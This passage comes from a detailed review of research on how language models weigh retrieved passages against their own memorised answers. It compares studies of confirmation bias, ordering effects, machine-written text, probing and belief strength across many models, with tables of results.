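PaLM2 and Llama2-7B favoured whichever passage came last, and ChatGPT slightly favoured whichever came first. Only GPT-4 was barely affected by order. Llama2-7B still leaned towards memory on average, choosing the last passage 82.8% of the time when it agreed with the model's memory and 66.7% of the time when it did not. But that difference of about 16 points is small compared with the 49.5 points by which its ratio changed when the passages swapped places. Search tools rank their results rather than presenting them in random order, so with a model like Llama2-7B, the ranking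 would have determined more answers than the model's memory did.

ChatGPT also tended to choose the longer passage, and it handled scattered evidence poorly. StrategyQA lists supporting facts separately, but the researchers merged them into a single passage in most experiments. When they kept the facts supporting ChatGPT's chosen answer separate, it switched to the other answer, whose evidence was still in one passage, in 38.2% of cases.

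### True-or-false questions

When two StrategyQA passages opposed the memory answer and only one supported it, five of the eight models still chose it more often than the rival answer. The table gives the memorization ratios and the share of "uncertain" answers, which the ratios exclude.

| Model | 0 against 2 | 1 against 2 | 2 against 1 | Index | Uncertain at 1 against 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
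| Vicuna-7B | 44.9 | 86.1 | 89.8 | +75.9 | 1.2 |
| Llama2-7B | 11.5 | 70.8 | 89.1 | +59.9 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 13.0 | 46.0 | 88.7 | +34.7 | 20.6 |
| Qwen-7B | 9.5 | 55.1 | 76.3 | +31.4 | 3.1 |
| Llama2-70B | 11.6 | 48.7 | 80.7 | +29.4 | 3.2 |
| PaLM2 | 18.1 | 52.9 | 71.5 | +24.4 | 49.0 |
| Vicuna-33B | 32.1 | 52.0 | 59.3 | +11.3 | 1.9 |
| ChatGPT | 2.6 | 26.8 | 72.6 | −0.6 | 25.1 |

The models rank quite differently here than on PopQA. Vicuna-7B goes from almost no preference to the largest, Vicuna-33B falls from second place to seventh, and only GPT-4 has an index above 30 on both collections. A model's index on one kind of question is therefore a poor predictor of its index on another.

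PaLM2 answered "uncertain" on nearly half of its 500 questions when the passages supporting its memory were outnumbered, so its 52.9% ratio is based on about 135 memory answers and 120 rival ones. Vicuna-33B's ratio changed little with the number of passages, from 52.0% when the memory passages were outnumbered to 59.3% when they were in the majority. Vicuna-7B kept its answer 44.9% of the time when given two opposing passages and no supporting ones, so much of its score reflects resistance to opposing text rather than a choice between sources. That resistance is hard to defend, because its closed-book answers were right on 55.0% of the original true-or-false questions, little better than guessing.

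Some of the opposing passages were also weak. One, written to support the claim that selfies are more dangerous than plague, cited 259 deaths from selfies and 200 million from plague. A model may have rejected this passage because the evidence contradicted the claim, rather than because the claim conflicted with its memory.

### Right and wrong memories

If a model's memory is mostly right, a preference for memory-consistent passages could be a preference for true ones. To distinguish the two, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, separated questions that a model answered correctly closed-book from those it got wrong. They tested ChatGPT and seven open models of 3 to 20 billion parameters, from the FLAN, Baichuan2 and Llama2 families. From each collection of questions, they sampled 500 or 1,000 for which a Wikipedia search could find supporting evidence.

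Jin and colleagues first gave the models three passages that all contradicted the closed-book answer. The passages were false when that answer was right and true when it was wrong. Most models followed the passages in both cases, but ChatGPT kept to its memory more often when that memory was wrong. Its memorization ratio on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, was 18.1% for right memories and 50.7% for wrong ones. On TriviaQA, the figures were 19.6% and 39.4%. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill in a subject to overrate their ability.

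They describe the effect as emerging in more capable models, but there is little evidence for this beyond ChatGPT. Llama2-13B held to wrong memories more than right ones by 9.1 points on Natural Questions but only 2.2 on TriviaQA, and most of the smaller models did the opposite or showed almost no difference. ChatGPT's result may also depend on how its answers were scored. Only 25.8% of its closed-book answers on Natural Questions matched the reference answer exactly, although on average they contained 59.8% of the reference's words. If memories were judged by exact matching, some wordy but correct answers would have been counted as wrong, and ChatGPT would have appeared to hold to wrong memories when it repeated them.

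Jin and colleagues then gave the models ten passages, some truthful and some irrelevant, and added as many misleading passages as there were truthful ones. Accuracy fell for every model. The share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the reply dropped most for FLAN-UL2, by 29.3 points, and least for ChatGPT, by 11.0 points. ChatGPT also clearly favored its correct remembered answers more than the other models did. On questions where its memory was right, it repeated the remembered answer 69.2% of the time, compared with 45.5% to 51.1% for the other seven models. Even without misleading passages, the same measure reached only 63% to 85%, so 50% is not an exact neutral point.

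Jin and colleagues varied the mix of passages given to Llama2-7B from two truthful and none misleading, through equal numbers, to two misleading and none truthful. The model tended to follow whichever side had more passages, which they call majority rule. This agrees with the PopQA table above, where every model chose its memory answer more often when two of the three passages supported it than when only one did. Increasing the total number of passages did not always help, and they suggest that the model loses focus in a long input.

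In the experiment closest to that of Xie and colleagues, Jin and colleagues placed passages written from the model's own memory among other passages. Passages based on a wrong memory competed with truthful ones, while those based on a correct memory competed with invented ones. In both cases, the models were more inclined to choose the side that matched their memory, and larger, more capable models showed a stronger preference. Jin and colleagues then proposed a decoding method meant to reduce such errors.

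The wrong-memory case matters most because a reader that preferred true passages would have chosen the other side. The paper shows this result only in a chart without printed values, so the size of the preference is hard to compare with the index above. The design also doesn't show whether the models responded to agreement with their memory or to something else about text they had written.

A larger test had a similar result. According to the summary in *MillStone* (2025), Su and colleagues (2024) built ConflictBank, a collection of 533,000 claims with evidence, and found that models readily use external evidence but favor evidence consistent with their own memory.

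### Strength of the bias by model

Of the models from 2023, GPT-4 showed the most consistent preference for memory-consistent passages. It favoured them on both collections, at every equal split and in either order, and one such passage influenced it about as much as two opposing ones. Llama2-7B's preference on PopQA was weaker but harder to justify, since its memory was more often wrong than right. Vicuna-33B and Vicuna-7B each had a large index on one collection and a small one on the other, and the results for Llama2-70B and PaLM2 change sign depending on the questions or the number of passages.

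ChatGPT is the hardest model to classify. In the multiple-choice tests of Xie and colleagues, it usually followed the opposing side when that side had more passages. On PopQA, it favored the opposing side when each side had one passage, but favored its memory when each had two. Its index was moderate on PopQA and close to zero on StrategyQA, and its clearest asymmetry appeared when an opposing passage lacked an explanation. In the tests of Jin and colleagues, which scored free-text answers and included worked examples in the prompt, it showed the strongest preference for its memory of all eight models. The two studies also used different questions and filters, so they do not establish which of these differences changed the result.

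## Whether agreement with memory is what causes the preference

When GPT-4 chose a passage it had written over one ChatGPT had written, the chosen passage agreed with GPT-4's memory, but it also had GPT-4's own wording and, on many questions, the correct answer. Xie and colleagues' experiments varied several of these factors at once, so they can't show which one caused the preference.

The possible causes predict different results. If agreement with memory is the cause, a model should favour a passage that supports its remembered answer, whoever wrote it, and should have no preference between two answers it never held. If the wording is the cause, the model should favour the same wording even when it supports an answer the model never held. If the cause is that the opposing passages were badly made, models should follow well-made ones. Most of the experiments that tested these predictions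 date from before 2025 and used models that developers have since replaced, so their figures don't describe current models.

### Passages made by swapping names

Longpre and colleagues made their opposing passages by replacing one name throughout a real text. In one, the fashion designer Mary Quant guards the gates of heaven in place of Saint Peter. In samples of 80 to 100 passages, they judged the name grammatical in 84% of the altered texts and 98% of the originals. A model that still answers "Saint Peter" may therefore be reacting to a damaged text.

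They also tried absurd replacements, such as the United Nations guarding the gates. When a name replaced a date or number, the model returned to the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions whose answers had appeared in its training set. The researchers accept that a model has good reason to doubt such a text.

Damaged text cannot explain the whole effect, though. With ordinary name swaps, the model's memorization ratio was 27.1% on test questions whose answers had appeared in its training set and 1.5% on those whose answers had not. The researchers altered both groups of passages in the same way. Clumsy editing should therefore have affected both, so the difference suggests that memory contributes to the effect.

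The researchers had trained these T5-family models specifically to answer such questions, and how much a model ignored the page depended heavily on that training. Models trained with less relevant passages answered from memory more often, as one would expect if they had learned that retrieved text was unreliable. Adding altered passages to the training data cut the 27.1% to 1.9%.

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, used the same technique with several documents per question. When they altered every document, a memorization ratio of 2% to 15% remained. When they altered only some, the model favoured the original answer. Confirmation bias could explain this preference, but the model could also have detected the alterations and relied on the intact documents.

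### Real documents and wrong memories

Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) used unaltered documents in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. They took six collections of questions paired with documents, had each model answer without seeing the documents, and kept only the questions where its answer was wrong and contradicted the document. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, but according to the document it was cholera. The filtering left thousands of questions in most collections, such as 6,916 of the 12,836 in Natural Questions for Llama2-7B.

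The models then answered again, this time given the document. Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer on 0.4% to 3.4% of questions, depending on the collection, and Mixtral-8x7B on 0.1% to 6.2%. Longpre and colleagues had reported rates of up to 20% for a model trained on Natural Questions and up to 75% for one trained on news questions. The models misread the document much more often than they kept a wrong answer from memory. Llama2-7B switched to a different wrong answer on 21.3% of questions on average.

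Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models ignoring a contradicting document is not a significant practical problem. However, their comparison with earlier work is loose because, besides different documents, they used newer models and a prompt that told the models to extract the answer directly from the text. Many of the closed-book answers were also probably guesses, which a model should give up easily. For example, nobody can say from memory who was the main performer at "this year's halftime show" without knowing the year.

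A later study, *ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found the same contrast between real and altered documents, with memorization ratios of 8% to 21% for a model given real documents and 59% to 75% for counterfactual ones. The earlier study's ratios for Llama2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, calculated the same way, range from about 0.1% to 8%. The newer result is therefore somewhat less reassuring about real documents, but it confirms that experiments with counterfactual text greatly exaggerate how often models answer from memory instead of the document. Part of the gap may also arise because a counterfactual document usually contradicts a correct answer in the model's memory.

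### Inserting the remembered answer

Kortukov and colleagues looked at the few questions on which a model had kept its wrong answer. In many of them, that answer appeared in the document. One model first answered "Beyoncé" to a question about the halftime show, and gave the same answer after reading a document that named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. Across the six collections, Llama2-7B's wrong answer appeared in 5% to 28% of all the documents, but in 32% to 88% of those where the model kept it.

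This is only a correlation. A document that mentions both Beyoncé and Coldplay is harder to read because it contains two performers who could answer the question, so even a reader with no prior belief would pick the wrong one from it more often than from a document that named only Coldplay. The question may also be ambiguous, since Beyoncé did perform.

To separate these possibilities, the researchers added the model's wrong answer to the same documents, after the words "Unrelated text". For a question about which station besides BBC Radio 5 would broadcast a game, they added the line "Unrelated text: talkSPORT" after the document. The question, document and model were the same in both runs, so differences in difficulty or ambiguity between documents cannot explain a change in the answers. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model kept its wrong answer. The "gap" columns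 show how many percentage points more often it did so when the original document happened to contain that answer.

| Questions | Llama2-7B | Gap | After insertion | Mixtral-8x7B | Gap | After insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.4 | +8.8 | 12.5 | 1.7 | +10.0 | 8.4 |
| SQuAD | 0.4 | +4.0 | 12.0 | 0.1 | +2.1 | 2.8 |
| NewsQA | 0.8 | +4.8 | 7.6 | 0.5 | +3.3 | 4.5 |
| TriviaQA | 3.4 | +8.7 | 11.0 | 6.2 | +5.9 | 16.1 |
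| SearchQA | 2.2 | +6.6 | 6.6 | 3.4 | +9.5 | 8.0 |
| HotpotQA | 1.3 | +10.7 | 7.3 | 1.2 | +6.0 | 4.3 |

The insertion raised the rate in all twelve cases, by between 2.7 and 11.6 points, although the prompt labelled the added words as irrelevant. The researchers call the effect "parametric bias" and suggest that it could explain the preference Xie and colleagues found. This fits an earlier result from Xie and colleagues, in which ChatGPT chose its remembered answer almost as often when the supporting passage was cut to a bare statement of that answer, which suggests that mentioning the answer is enough to produce the preference.

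The main experiments lack an important control. The inserted answer stood directly before the question, and a model might repeat any plausible name in that position. To test for this, the researchers would have to insert a different wrong answer, such as another radio station, and count how often the model gave it. If the model did so just as often, the cause would be distraction rather than agreement with memory.

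On SearchQA, the insertion also did less damage than the table suggests. Llama2-7B kept its remembered answer 4.4 points more often, but its correct answers fell by only 1.0 point, so most of the increase came from questions it would have got wrong anyway. On SQuAD, however, correct answers fell by 13 points.

The reverse experiment had a weaker effect. When the researchers blanked out the first part of the remembered answer wherever it appeared in a document, the models kept that answer at most 1.8 points less often. The share of correct answers did not rise, and in most collections it fell slightly. If the mention alone had misled the models, removing it should have led them to the right answer. Kortukov and colleagues infer that some of these errors come from limited reading ability. In further tests, larger models seemed less affected, and additional training reduced the bias but did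 not remove it.

### Machine-written text

Kortukov and colleagues gave the models one document per question. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan and colleagues (2024) gave models two passages per question, one human-written and one machine-written, to test whether the machine-written one had an advantage. The first was the top Wikipedia passage from a search, and the second was written by a language model to about the same length. They kept only questions on which the two passages led to different answers and only one answer was right, and put the passages in random order.

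The models strongly favoured the generated text. When only the Wikipedia passage was right, GPT-4 answered 17.7% of the questions from Natural Questions correctly, although it had answered all of them correctly from the Wikipedia passage alone. When only the generated passage was right, it answered 91.3% correctly.

Confirmation bias could explain the preference, since a passage that a model writes will often contain what it remembers. To test this, Tan and colleagues collected closed-book answers and kept only the questions where that answer matched neither passage. For GPT-3.5 reading its own text, this left 457 of 857 questions. The table gives the results, in percent, for questions on which the Wikipedia passage was right.

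| Reader | Writer of the generated passage | Followed generated passage | Followed Wikipedia | Gave closed-book answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 67.8 | 12.9 | 0.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama2-13B | 67.2 | 15.3 | 1.2 |
| Llama2-13B | GPT-3.5 | 62.4 | 26.8 | 1.1 |
| Llama2-13B | Llama2-13B | 69.9 | 18.7 | 1.4 |

The preference hardly changed. Tan and colleagues measure it as the difference between the first two percentages divided by their sum, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the model always follows the generated text. For GPT-3.5 reading its own passages, the score was 0.66 before the exclusion and 0.68 after it. For Llama2-13B, it fell from 0.60 to 0.58. The excluded questions may have included some where memory matched the Wikipedia passage, which would have lowered the score before the exclusion, so the small change doesn't prove that agreement had no effect. But a model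 can clearly have a strong preference for one of two passages without agreeing with either.

The researchers found two other likely causes. First, the generated passages resembled the questions more closely. On TriviaQA, their average word overlap with the question was 0.37, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for the Wikipedia passages. The preference was generally stronger where this gap was wider. Second, the Wikipedia passages were fragments, because search systems cut articles into pieces of about 100 words.

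To test the effect of completeness, Tan and colleagues let the models write longer passages and then cut them to the same length. On Natural Questions, with similarity held nearly constant, Llama2-13B's preference fell from 0.61 with complete passages to 0.22 with cut ones, and GPT-3.5's fell from 0.75 to 0.48. On TriviaQA, GPT-3.5's preference fell only from 0.64 to 0.57. Cutting at the end of a sentence instead of partway through one made little difference, so the preference depended on whether the passage was complete in meaning. This would also affect real search results, since a model could prefer an intact page to one that a search tool has broken up, regardless of content.

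Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70B reword human-written passages while keeping the content. When a model's own version and the human original were equally true or equally false, the model chose its own between 41% and 59% of the time, close to chance. The difference in how the passages were made reconciles the two studies. In a smaller test with 100 passages, Chen and colleagues had the models write new text directly from the question and its answer. GPT-3.5 then preferred the generated passage 86% of the time on Natural Questions and 75% on MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries. Llama-2-70B did so only 38% and 57% of the time. For GPT-3.5, at least, machine authorship mattered much less than whether the passage was written to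 answer that exact question.

The same study contains some of the better evidence that memory matters. Chen and colleagues asked each question five times without documents and sorted the questions by how often the model was right. They then gave the model a true passage and a false one. On MS MARCO, GPT-3.5 chose the true passage 59.5% of the time for questions it had never answered correctly from memory, 66.6% for those it had sometimes answered correctly, and 79% for those it had always answered correctly. For the same three groups, Llama-2-70B went from 57.2% to 70.5% to 80.9%. The passages were made the same way throughout, so a general preference for one style cannot explain these increases.

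The pattern was less regular on Natural Questions, where Llama-2-70B chose the true passage 75.4% of the time with no prior knowledge and 58.4% with partial knowledge. Questions that a model always answers correctly may also have clearer passages. The remembered answers to those questions were right, so the preference helped the model. The study shows that memory influences the choice, but not that models give memory too much weight.

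### Two passages that are both generated

Tan and colleagues' result applies to a different comparison from Xie and colleagues' main experiments, though it is sometimes used to question the confirmation bias they reported. In those experiments, language models wrote both passages, and both were complete and addressed the question directly. A general preference for complete, machine-written text would therefore not favour either passage.

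The two sides still differed in authorship for every model except ChatGPT, which had written the opposing passages for all the models. ChatGPT's preference for memory, measured by the index in the previous section, was much weaker than GPT-4's on both collections of questions, as one would expect if models favoured their own writing. But ChatGPT was the only control, and GPT-4 may simply have had firmer beliefs.

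Tan and colleagues provide some evidence that models favor their own writing. In the filtered data from Natural Questions, Llama2-13B's preference for generated text was 0.58 when it had written that text and 0.40 when GPT-3.5 had. The difference was much smaller for GPT-3.5, at 0.68 for its own text and 0.63 for Llama2-13B's. The four combinations used different sets of questions, so these gaps are only approximate.

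The filter's definition of memory is also a problem. The filter kept a question only if GPT-3.5 gave one answer when asked directly and a different one when it wrote a background passage, yet both answers came from the same weights. Xie and colleagues would probably have dropped such a question in their stability check, because the model had no stable answer. The filter removes agreement with the closed-book answer, but a self-written passage may still match the model's memory in its other details. This objection is weaker when the reader and the writer are different models, and GPT-3.5 favoured Llama2-13B's passages almost as strongly as its own.

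The experiment rules out confirmation bias as the main reason why models prefer machine-written passages to search results. It leaves open whether agreement with memory decides between two passages of the same kind. If the overfishing page and the runoff page are both complete articles about the lake, completeness and similarity don't distinguish them, and agreement with memory could still affect which one the model prefers.

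### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for the influence of memory while the model reads. Each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Gao, Bi and colleagues (*Probing Latent Knowledge Conflict for Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2025) compared the hidden states for statements that agreed with a model's memory and statements that contradicted it. They used about 700 samples and six model architectures, and the hidden states for the two kinds of statement formed visibly separate clusters.

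Authorship could also explain the clusters in the hidden states. As in the work of Xie and colleagues, the model itself wrote the agreeing statements and a different model wrote the contradicting ones.

Gao and colleagues also trained a small classifier, or probe, to detect conflicts with the model's memory from its hidden states. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe was right 97% of the time on data like its training data and 82% to 88% of the time on three other collections. The training data consisted of true facts and edited, false versions of them, and the researchers assumed that every edited fact contradicted the model's memory. The probe could therefore have learned to recognise statements that are false or implausible in general. Testing it on questions where the model's memory is wrong would show whether it detects conflict or falsehood, because in those cases the true statement conflicts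 with memory.

The probe is part of a system called CLEAR (Conflict-Localized and Enhanced Attention for RAG, where RAG is retrieval-augmented generation). CLEAR splits documents into single statements, marks those that conflict with memory, and trains the model to pay more attention to them. On one test, the system scored 74.4 for overlap with the correct answer when the probe was reasonably accurate, 61.7 without the probe, and 60.3 when the probe guessed at random. The marks evidently carried useful information, though it may not have been strictly about memory.

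The paper also claims that models amplify irrelevant text when it agrees with what they remember, but the support for this is weak. Adding irrelevant passages lowered the accuracy of three models by more than 10%, but the experiment did not compare irrelevant text that matched memory with irrelevant text that didn't. In one example, a model reads that ibuprofen is a common painkiller and concludes that it is suitable for pregnant women, but the example doesn't include the model's closed-book answer. The "Unrelated text" insertions are better evidence. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, the later version of the paper by Gao, Zhang and colleagues, renames the system ProbeRAG. Its conclusion lists two findings about hidden states, but doesn't include the claim that models amplify text that matches their memory.

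A probe can show that information is present in a model without showing that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change something inside the network and see whether the answers change. Huang and colleagues did this with the feed-forward networks in Llama 3 8B, the parts of each layer that earlier research had linked to storing facts. They found that some of these were unusually active when the model contradicted a document, and that turning them down made the model follow documents more often. Like inserting an answer, this is an intervention, so it supports a causal role for memory in a way that the clusters cannot.

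Huang and colleagues also trained the model to rely on retrieved text, so the finished system's scores reflect both changes. Feed-forward networks do more than store facts, so turning one down may affect reading in other ways. Later work has tried to be more selective. *CoRect* (2026) describes a method that, for each question, identifies which answer each layer favours, finds the layers where memory begins to suppress the document's answer, and corrects the hidden states there.

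These interventions test whether a model follows a document or its memory, not which of two documents it chooses. Memory stored in the same layers could well affect that choice, but a direct test would have to give a model one page that agrees with its memory and one that contradicts it, weaken those layers, and measure whether its preference for the agreeing page shrank.

### How much of the preference survives

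Later studies have mostly refuted the early claim that models routinely ignore a page that contradicts what they remember. With real documents, the models Kortukov and colleagues tested kept a wrong remembered answer only a few percent of the time, and a 2024-generation model did so perhaps one time in five at worst. The current systems tested in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* followed a single contradicting document almost every time.

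The preference among conflicting passages has held up better, but its size is uncertain. Inserting a remembered answer made models from 2023 keep it 3 to 12 percentage points more often, though distraction may explain some of that increase. On MS MARCO, the gap between questions a model always knew and those it never knew was 20 to 24 points, but some of that may be because the known questions were easier. Neither figure is on the same scale as GPT-4's index of 41, so subtracting them from it wouldn't show how much was due to GPT-4's preference for its own writing.

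A cleaner experiment is possible, because whether a passage is "memory-consistent" depends on which model reads it. Researchers could have an unrelated model write one passage for each answer, then give the same pair to two models with opposite beliefs, such as one that would have answered "overfishing" and one that would have answered "runoff". Any advantage in style, completeness or truth would push both models towards the same passage, so if each preferred the passage that matched its own answer, the difference would have to come from their beliefs.

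## How the strength of a belief changes what a model accepts

Two models can both answer "overfishing" but hold that answer with different strength. One may give it every time, while the other gives it only slightly more often than "runoff". By the Bayesian standard, the first model should need more contrary evidence to switch, if its confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers have tested whether models behave this way, mostly on systems from 2025 and 2026.

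Researchers can't measure the strength of a model's belief directly, so their studies use stand-ins, such as the probability the model gives its closed-book answer or how famous the subject is. As *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) points out, these studies estimate the strength of the belief rather than set it. Questions about famous subjects may therefore differ from other questions in more than the strength of the model's belief.

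*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) reports that a model's answer alone is also a poor guide to how it will respond to new evidence. An ideal reader would form the same belief from a list of 64 observations as from a summary of their counts. But in models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, a summary carried as much weight as a few dozen written-out observations, whether it reported 8 or 64.

### Confidence and acceptance in 2024

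*ClashEval*, an early study of how confidence affects acceptance, gave six models source texts in which the answer had been altered by varying amounts. Its 1,294 questions covered drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. For the three models whose word probabilities were available, it measured confidence as the average probability of the words in the answer the model gave without the text. Each extra 10 percentage points of confidence made a model 1 to 4.5 points less likely to adopt the document's answer, depending on the subject. Even at the steepest slope, going from no confidence to complete confidence would lower the adoption rate by only 45 points.

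GPT-4o was overconfident in its closed-book answers. It gave them an average probability of 67.5%, but only 46.7% were right. On news questions, the average probability was 46.9% and only 8.8% were right. A model that stuck to its answers in proportion to these probabilities would have given its memory too much weight.

The size of the contradiction also mattered. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It adopted the document's figure when that was 30 mg, the correct dose, or 45 mg, but kept its own answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. Rejecting a tenfold overdose is sensible, but the same tendency would make a model reject a true page that reported something very surprising.

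For each question, the researchers also added four documents chosen for their similarity to the question. When GPT-4o's memory was right and the original page was wrong, the model adopted the wrong answer 38.3% of the time, down from 58.2% without the extra documents. The results do not show which answers the extra documents supported, so those documents may have supported the model's memory or only reduced the false page's influence.

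### Famous facts and obscure ones

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata tested five newer models on 450 PopQA questions. He divided the questions into three equal groups by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, which ranged from a few dozen to nearly half a million. The contradicting document was a single sentence that named a random entity of the right type, such as another director for a film, so it was almost always false.

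In one condition, the sentence came directly before the question. In another, the conversation already contained the model's closed-book answer as its own earlier reply, and the user then said that a new source disagreed, gave the sentence and repeated the question. The table shows how often each model followed the sentence, in percent.

| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | After its own answer, least famous third | After its own answer, most famous third |
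|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

With the sentence alone, the subject's fame made almost no difference, except for Llama. Once the models had stated an answer, all of them resisted more on famous subjects, though Gemini only slightly more. DeepSeek's figures are low partly because it hedged, giving neither answer on 25.5% of questions.

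Jeripity Venkata summarises the effect of fame with a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of following the sentence change as page views rise. The coefficients lie between −0.38 and −0.50 for each unit of the natural logarithm of page views, and one unit means about 2.7 times as many views. Claude's coefficient is −0.39, so an increase of one unit multiplies the odds by e^−0.39, or about 0.68, which cuts them by about a third.

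Suppose Claude follows the sentence 90% of the time for a certain film, or odds of 9 to 1. The odds would fall to about 6.1 to 1 (86%) for a film with 2.7 times as many page views, and to about 3.7 to 1 (79%) for one with ten times as many. Gemini has the steepest coefficient, −0.50, but its rate fell by only 1.5 points between the least and most famous subjects. It follows nearly every sentence, so even a large change in the odds affects few answers. Its coefficient is also very uncertain, with a range from −0.90 to −0.10.

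Xie and colleagues had found the same effect of popularity in models from 2023. The effect would make sense if models know famous facts better, and Llama's results provide some evidence that it does. When the user only reminded the model of its earlier answer, Llama followed the contradicting sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong from memory and 56.6% of those it had got right. This is the reverse of the pattern Jin and colleagues reported for ChatGPT. GPT-5.5 followed the contradicting sentence about 98% of the time in both groups. Some of these sentences were absurd, such as one that said an Assyrian king was the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

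Fame may matter less for facts that change. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found in its experiments that how changeable a fact was predicted resistance better than its popularity did. Models were harder to persuade on changeable facts, where memory is most likely to be out of date. Jeripity Venkata looked for the same effect by counting edits to each subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and found none. However, PopQA consists mostly of stable facts, such as a film's director, and the edit counts covered the whole entry rather than the one fact in question.

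### A stated answer is not a second page

None of Jeripity Venkata's experiments gave a model two conflicting pages, but he argues that the results also apply when pages disagree. In his view, a page that agrees with the model's memory prompts the model to use that memory, just as an earlier answer in the conversation does. He infers this from older work, including that of Xie and colleagues, and there are good reasons to doubt the inference.

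A model can stick to an earlier answer simply because the answer is visible. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, separated this effect from belief. They asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city, then gave them advice supposedly from another model, whose accuracy was stated. In half the trials the model could see its first answer, and in the other half "xx" replaced it. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. The model's weights, and so its memory of the city, were the same in both conditions.

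Kumaran and colleagues also found that models gave opposing advice too much weight compared with agreeing advice, which is the opposite of what confirmation bias predicts. A model can thus be reluctant to abandon an answer it has stated and can still see, yet overreact to contrary evidence. That reluctance therefore does not reliably predict how the model would weigh an agreeing page against a dissenting one.

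The two-turn prompt in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* also included a warning that the new source disagreed, which may account for some of the added resistance. When the user instead wrote "You said" followed by the model's answer, all in one message, GPT-5.5 still followed the contradicting sentence 98.2% of the time. Including the remembered answer in the prompt was evidently not enough to make GPT-5.5 keep it.

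Unlike either prompt, a retrieved page can offer evidence and comes from a third party. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gives more direct support for the extension to retrieved pages. In that study, models needed more evidence to change an answer once they had a page supporting each side.

### Claims from users and documents

A contradicting claim can come from the user as well as from a page. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared the influence of memory, users and documents in 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. The models answered multiple-choice questions on common sense and school mathematics. Before each question, the researchers could insert a claim attributed to the user, a claim attributed to a document, or both. Each claim could be right or wrong.

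Models relied more on documents than on users in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. The difference was modest and almost vanished when the claims included details specific to the question. Kawada and Kellis found a similar pattern on arithmetic problems, where models gave their own prior more weight when a user stated a conflicting value than when a tool returned the same value.

This does not mean that the models relied more on documents than on memory. Li and colleagues estimate that memory accounted for 44.3% of the total influence on average, and 77.1% in the GPT-4o family. These figures probably overstate memory's influence, because the calculation compares a correct memory with an incorrect one, but a correct document with no document.

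When a model's memory was right and it was shown a single wrong claim, it kept the right answer only 31% to 41% of the time on average, depending on the questions and the source. When its memory was wrong and the claim was right, it accepted the correction 78% to 90% of the time. Li and colleagues call such models "impressionable" because they accept good and bad claims alike. The models accepted these claims even though they contained little or no supporting argument.

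### Opposite beliefs in two languages

The previous section proposed giving the same pair of passages to two models with opposite beliefs. A single model can come close to this if it has learned a fact correctly in one language and wrongly in another. For example, GPT-4o-mini answered 52.7% of a set of PopQA questions correctly in English but 27.6% in Chinese. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used such differences to study conflict in ten languages in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*. They tested six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Qwen3, on material from Xie and colleagues' collections.

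The models kept a correct answer on 13.4% of PopQA questions and 28.4% of StrategyQA questions when given one contradicting passage in the language of the question. Zhao and colleagues then gave them two passages in different languages, one true and one false, and asked the question in one of those languages. This tests how the models handle conflicting pages, and it can compare questions a model could answer from memory only in the language it was asked in with questions it could answer from memory only in the other language.

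When the question was in the language of the true passage, all six models were more accurate on both collections if they had a correct belief in that language, by 1.7 to 15.8 percentage points. On PopQA, for example, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 66.4% with a correct belief and 59.5% with a wrong one. When the question was in the language of the false passage, a correct belief in that language still improved accuracy in 10 of 12 comparisons, though usually by less than 8 points.

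The belief that the question activated affected which passage the model chose, but whether the passage was in the same language as the question mattered much more. On PopQA facts that GPT-4o-mini knew in both languages, it was right 66.0% of the time when the question was in the same language as the true passage and 29.1% when it was in the same language as the false one.

In the caption of the results table, the paper's categories refer to whether the two passages are true, but in the text they refer to the state of the model's memory in the two languages. Only the second meaning fits the results, because several models reached 50% accuracy or more in the "false, false" category, which would hardly be possible if both passages were false. The comparison also uses different questions for each state of memory, and the researchers switched off the models' thinking modes.

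### Investment views against a majority of arguments

A belief can also be an attitude rather than a fact. In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked six models whether to buy or sell 427 large American stocks. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote eight arguments for each stock, half for buying and half for selling. The arguments described invented events, and each predicted a 5% price change.

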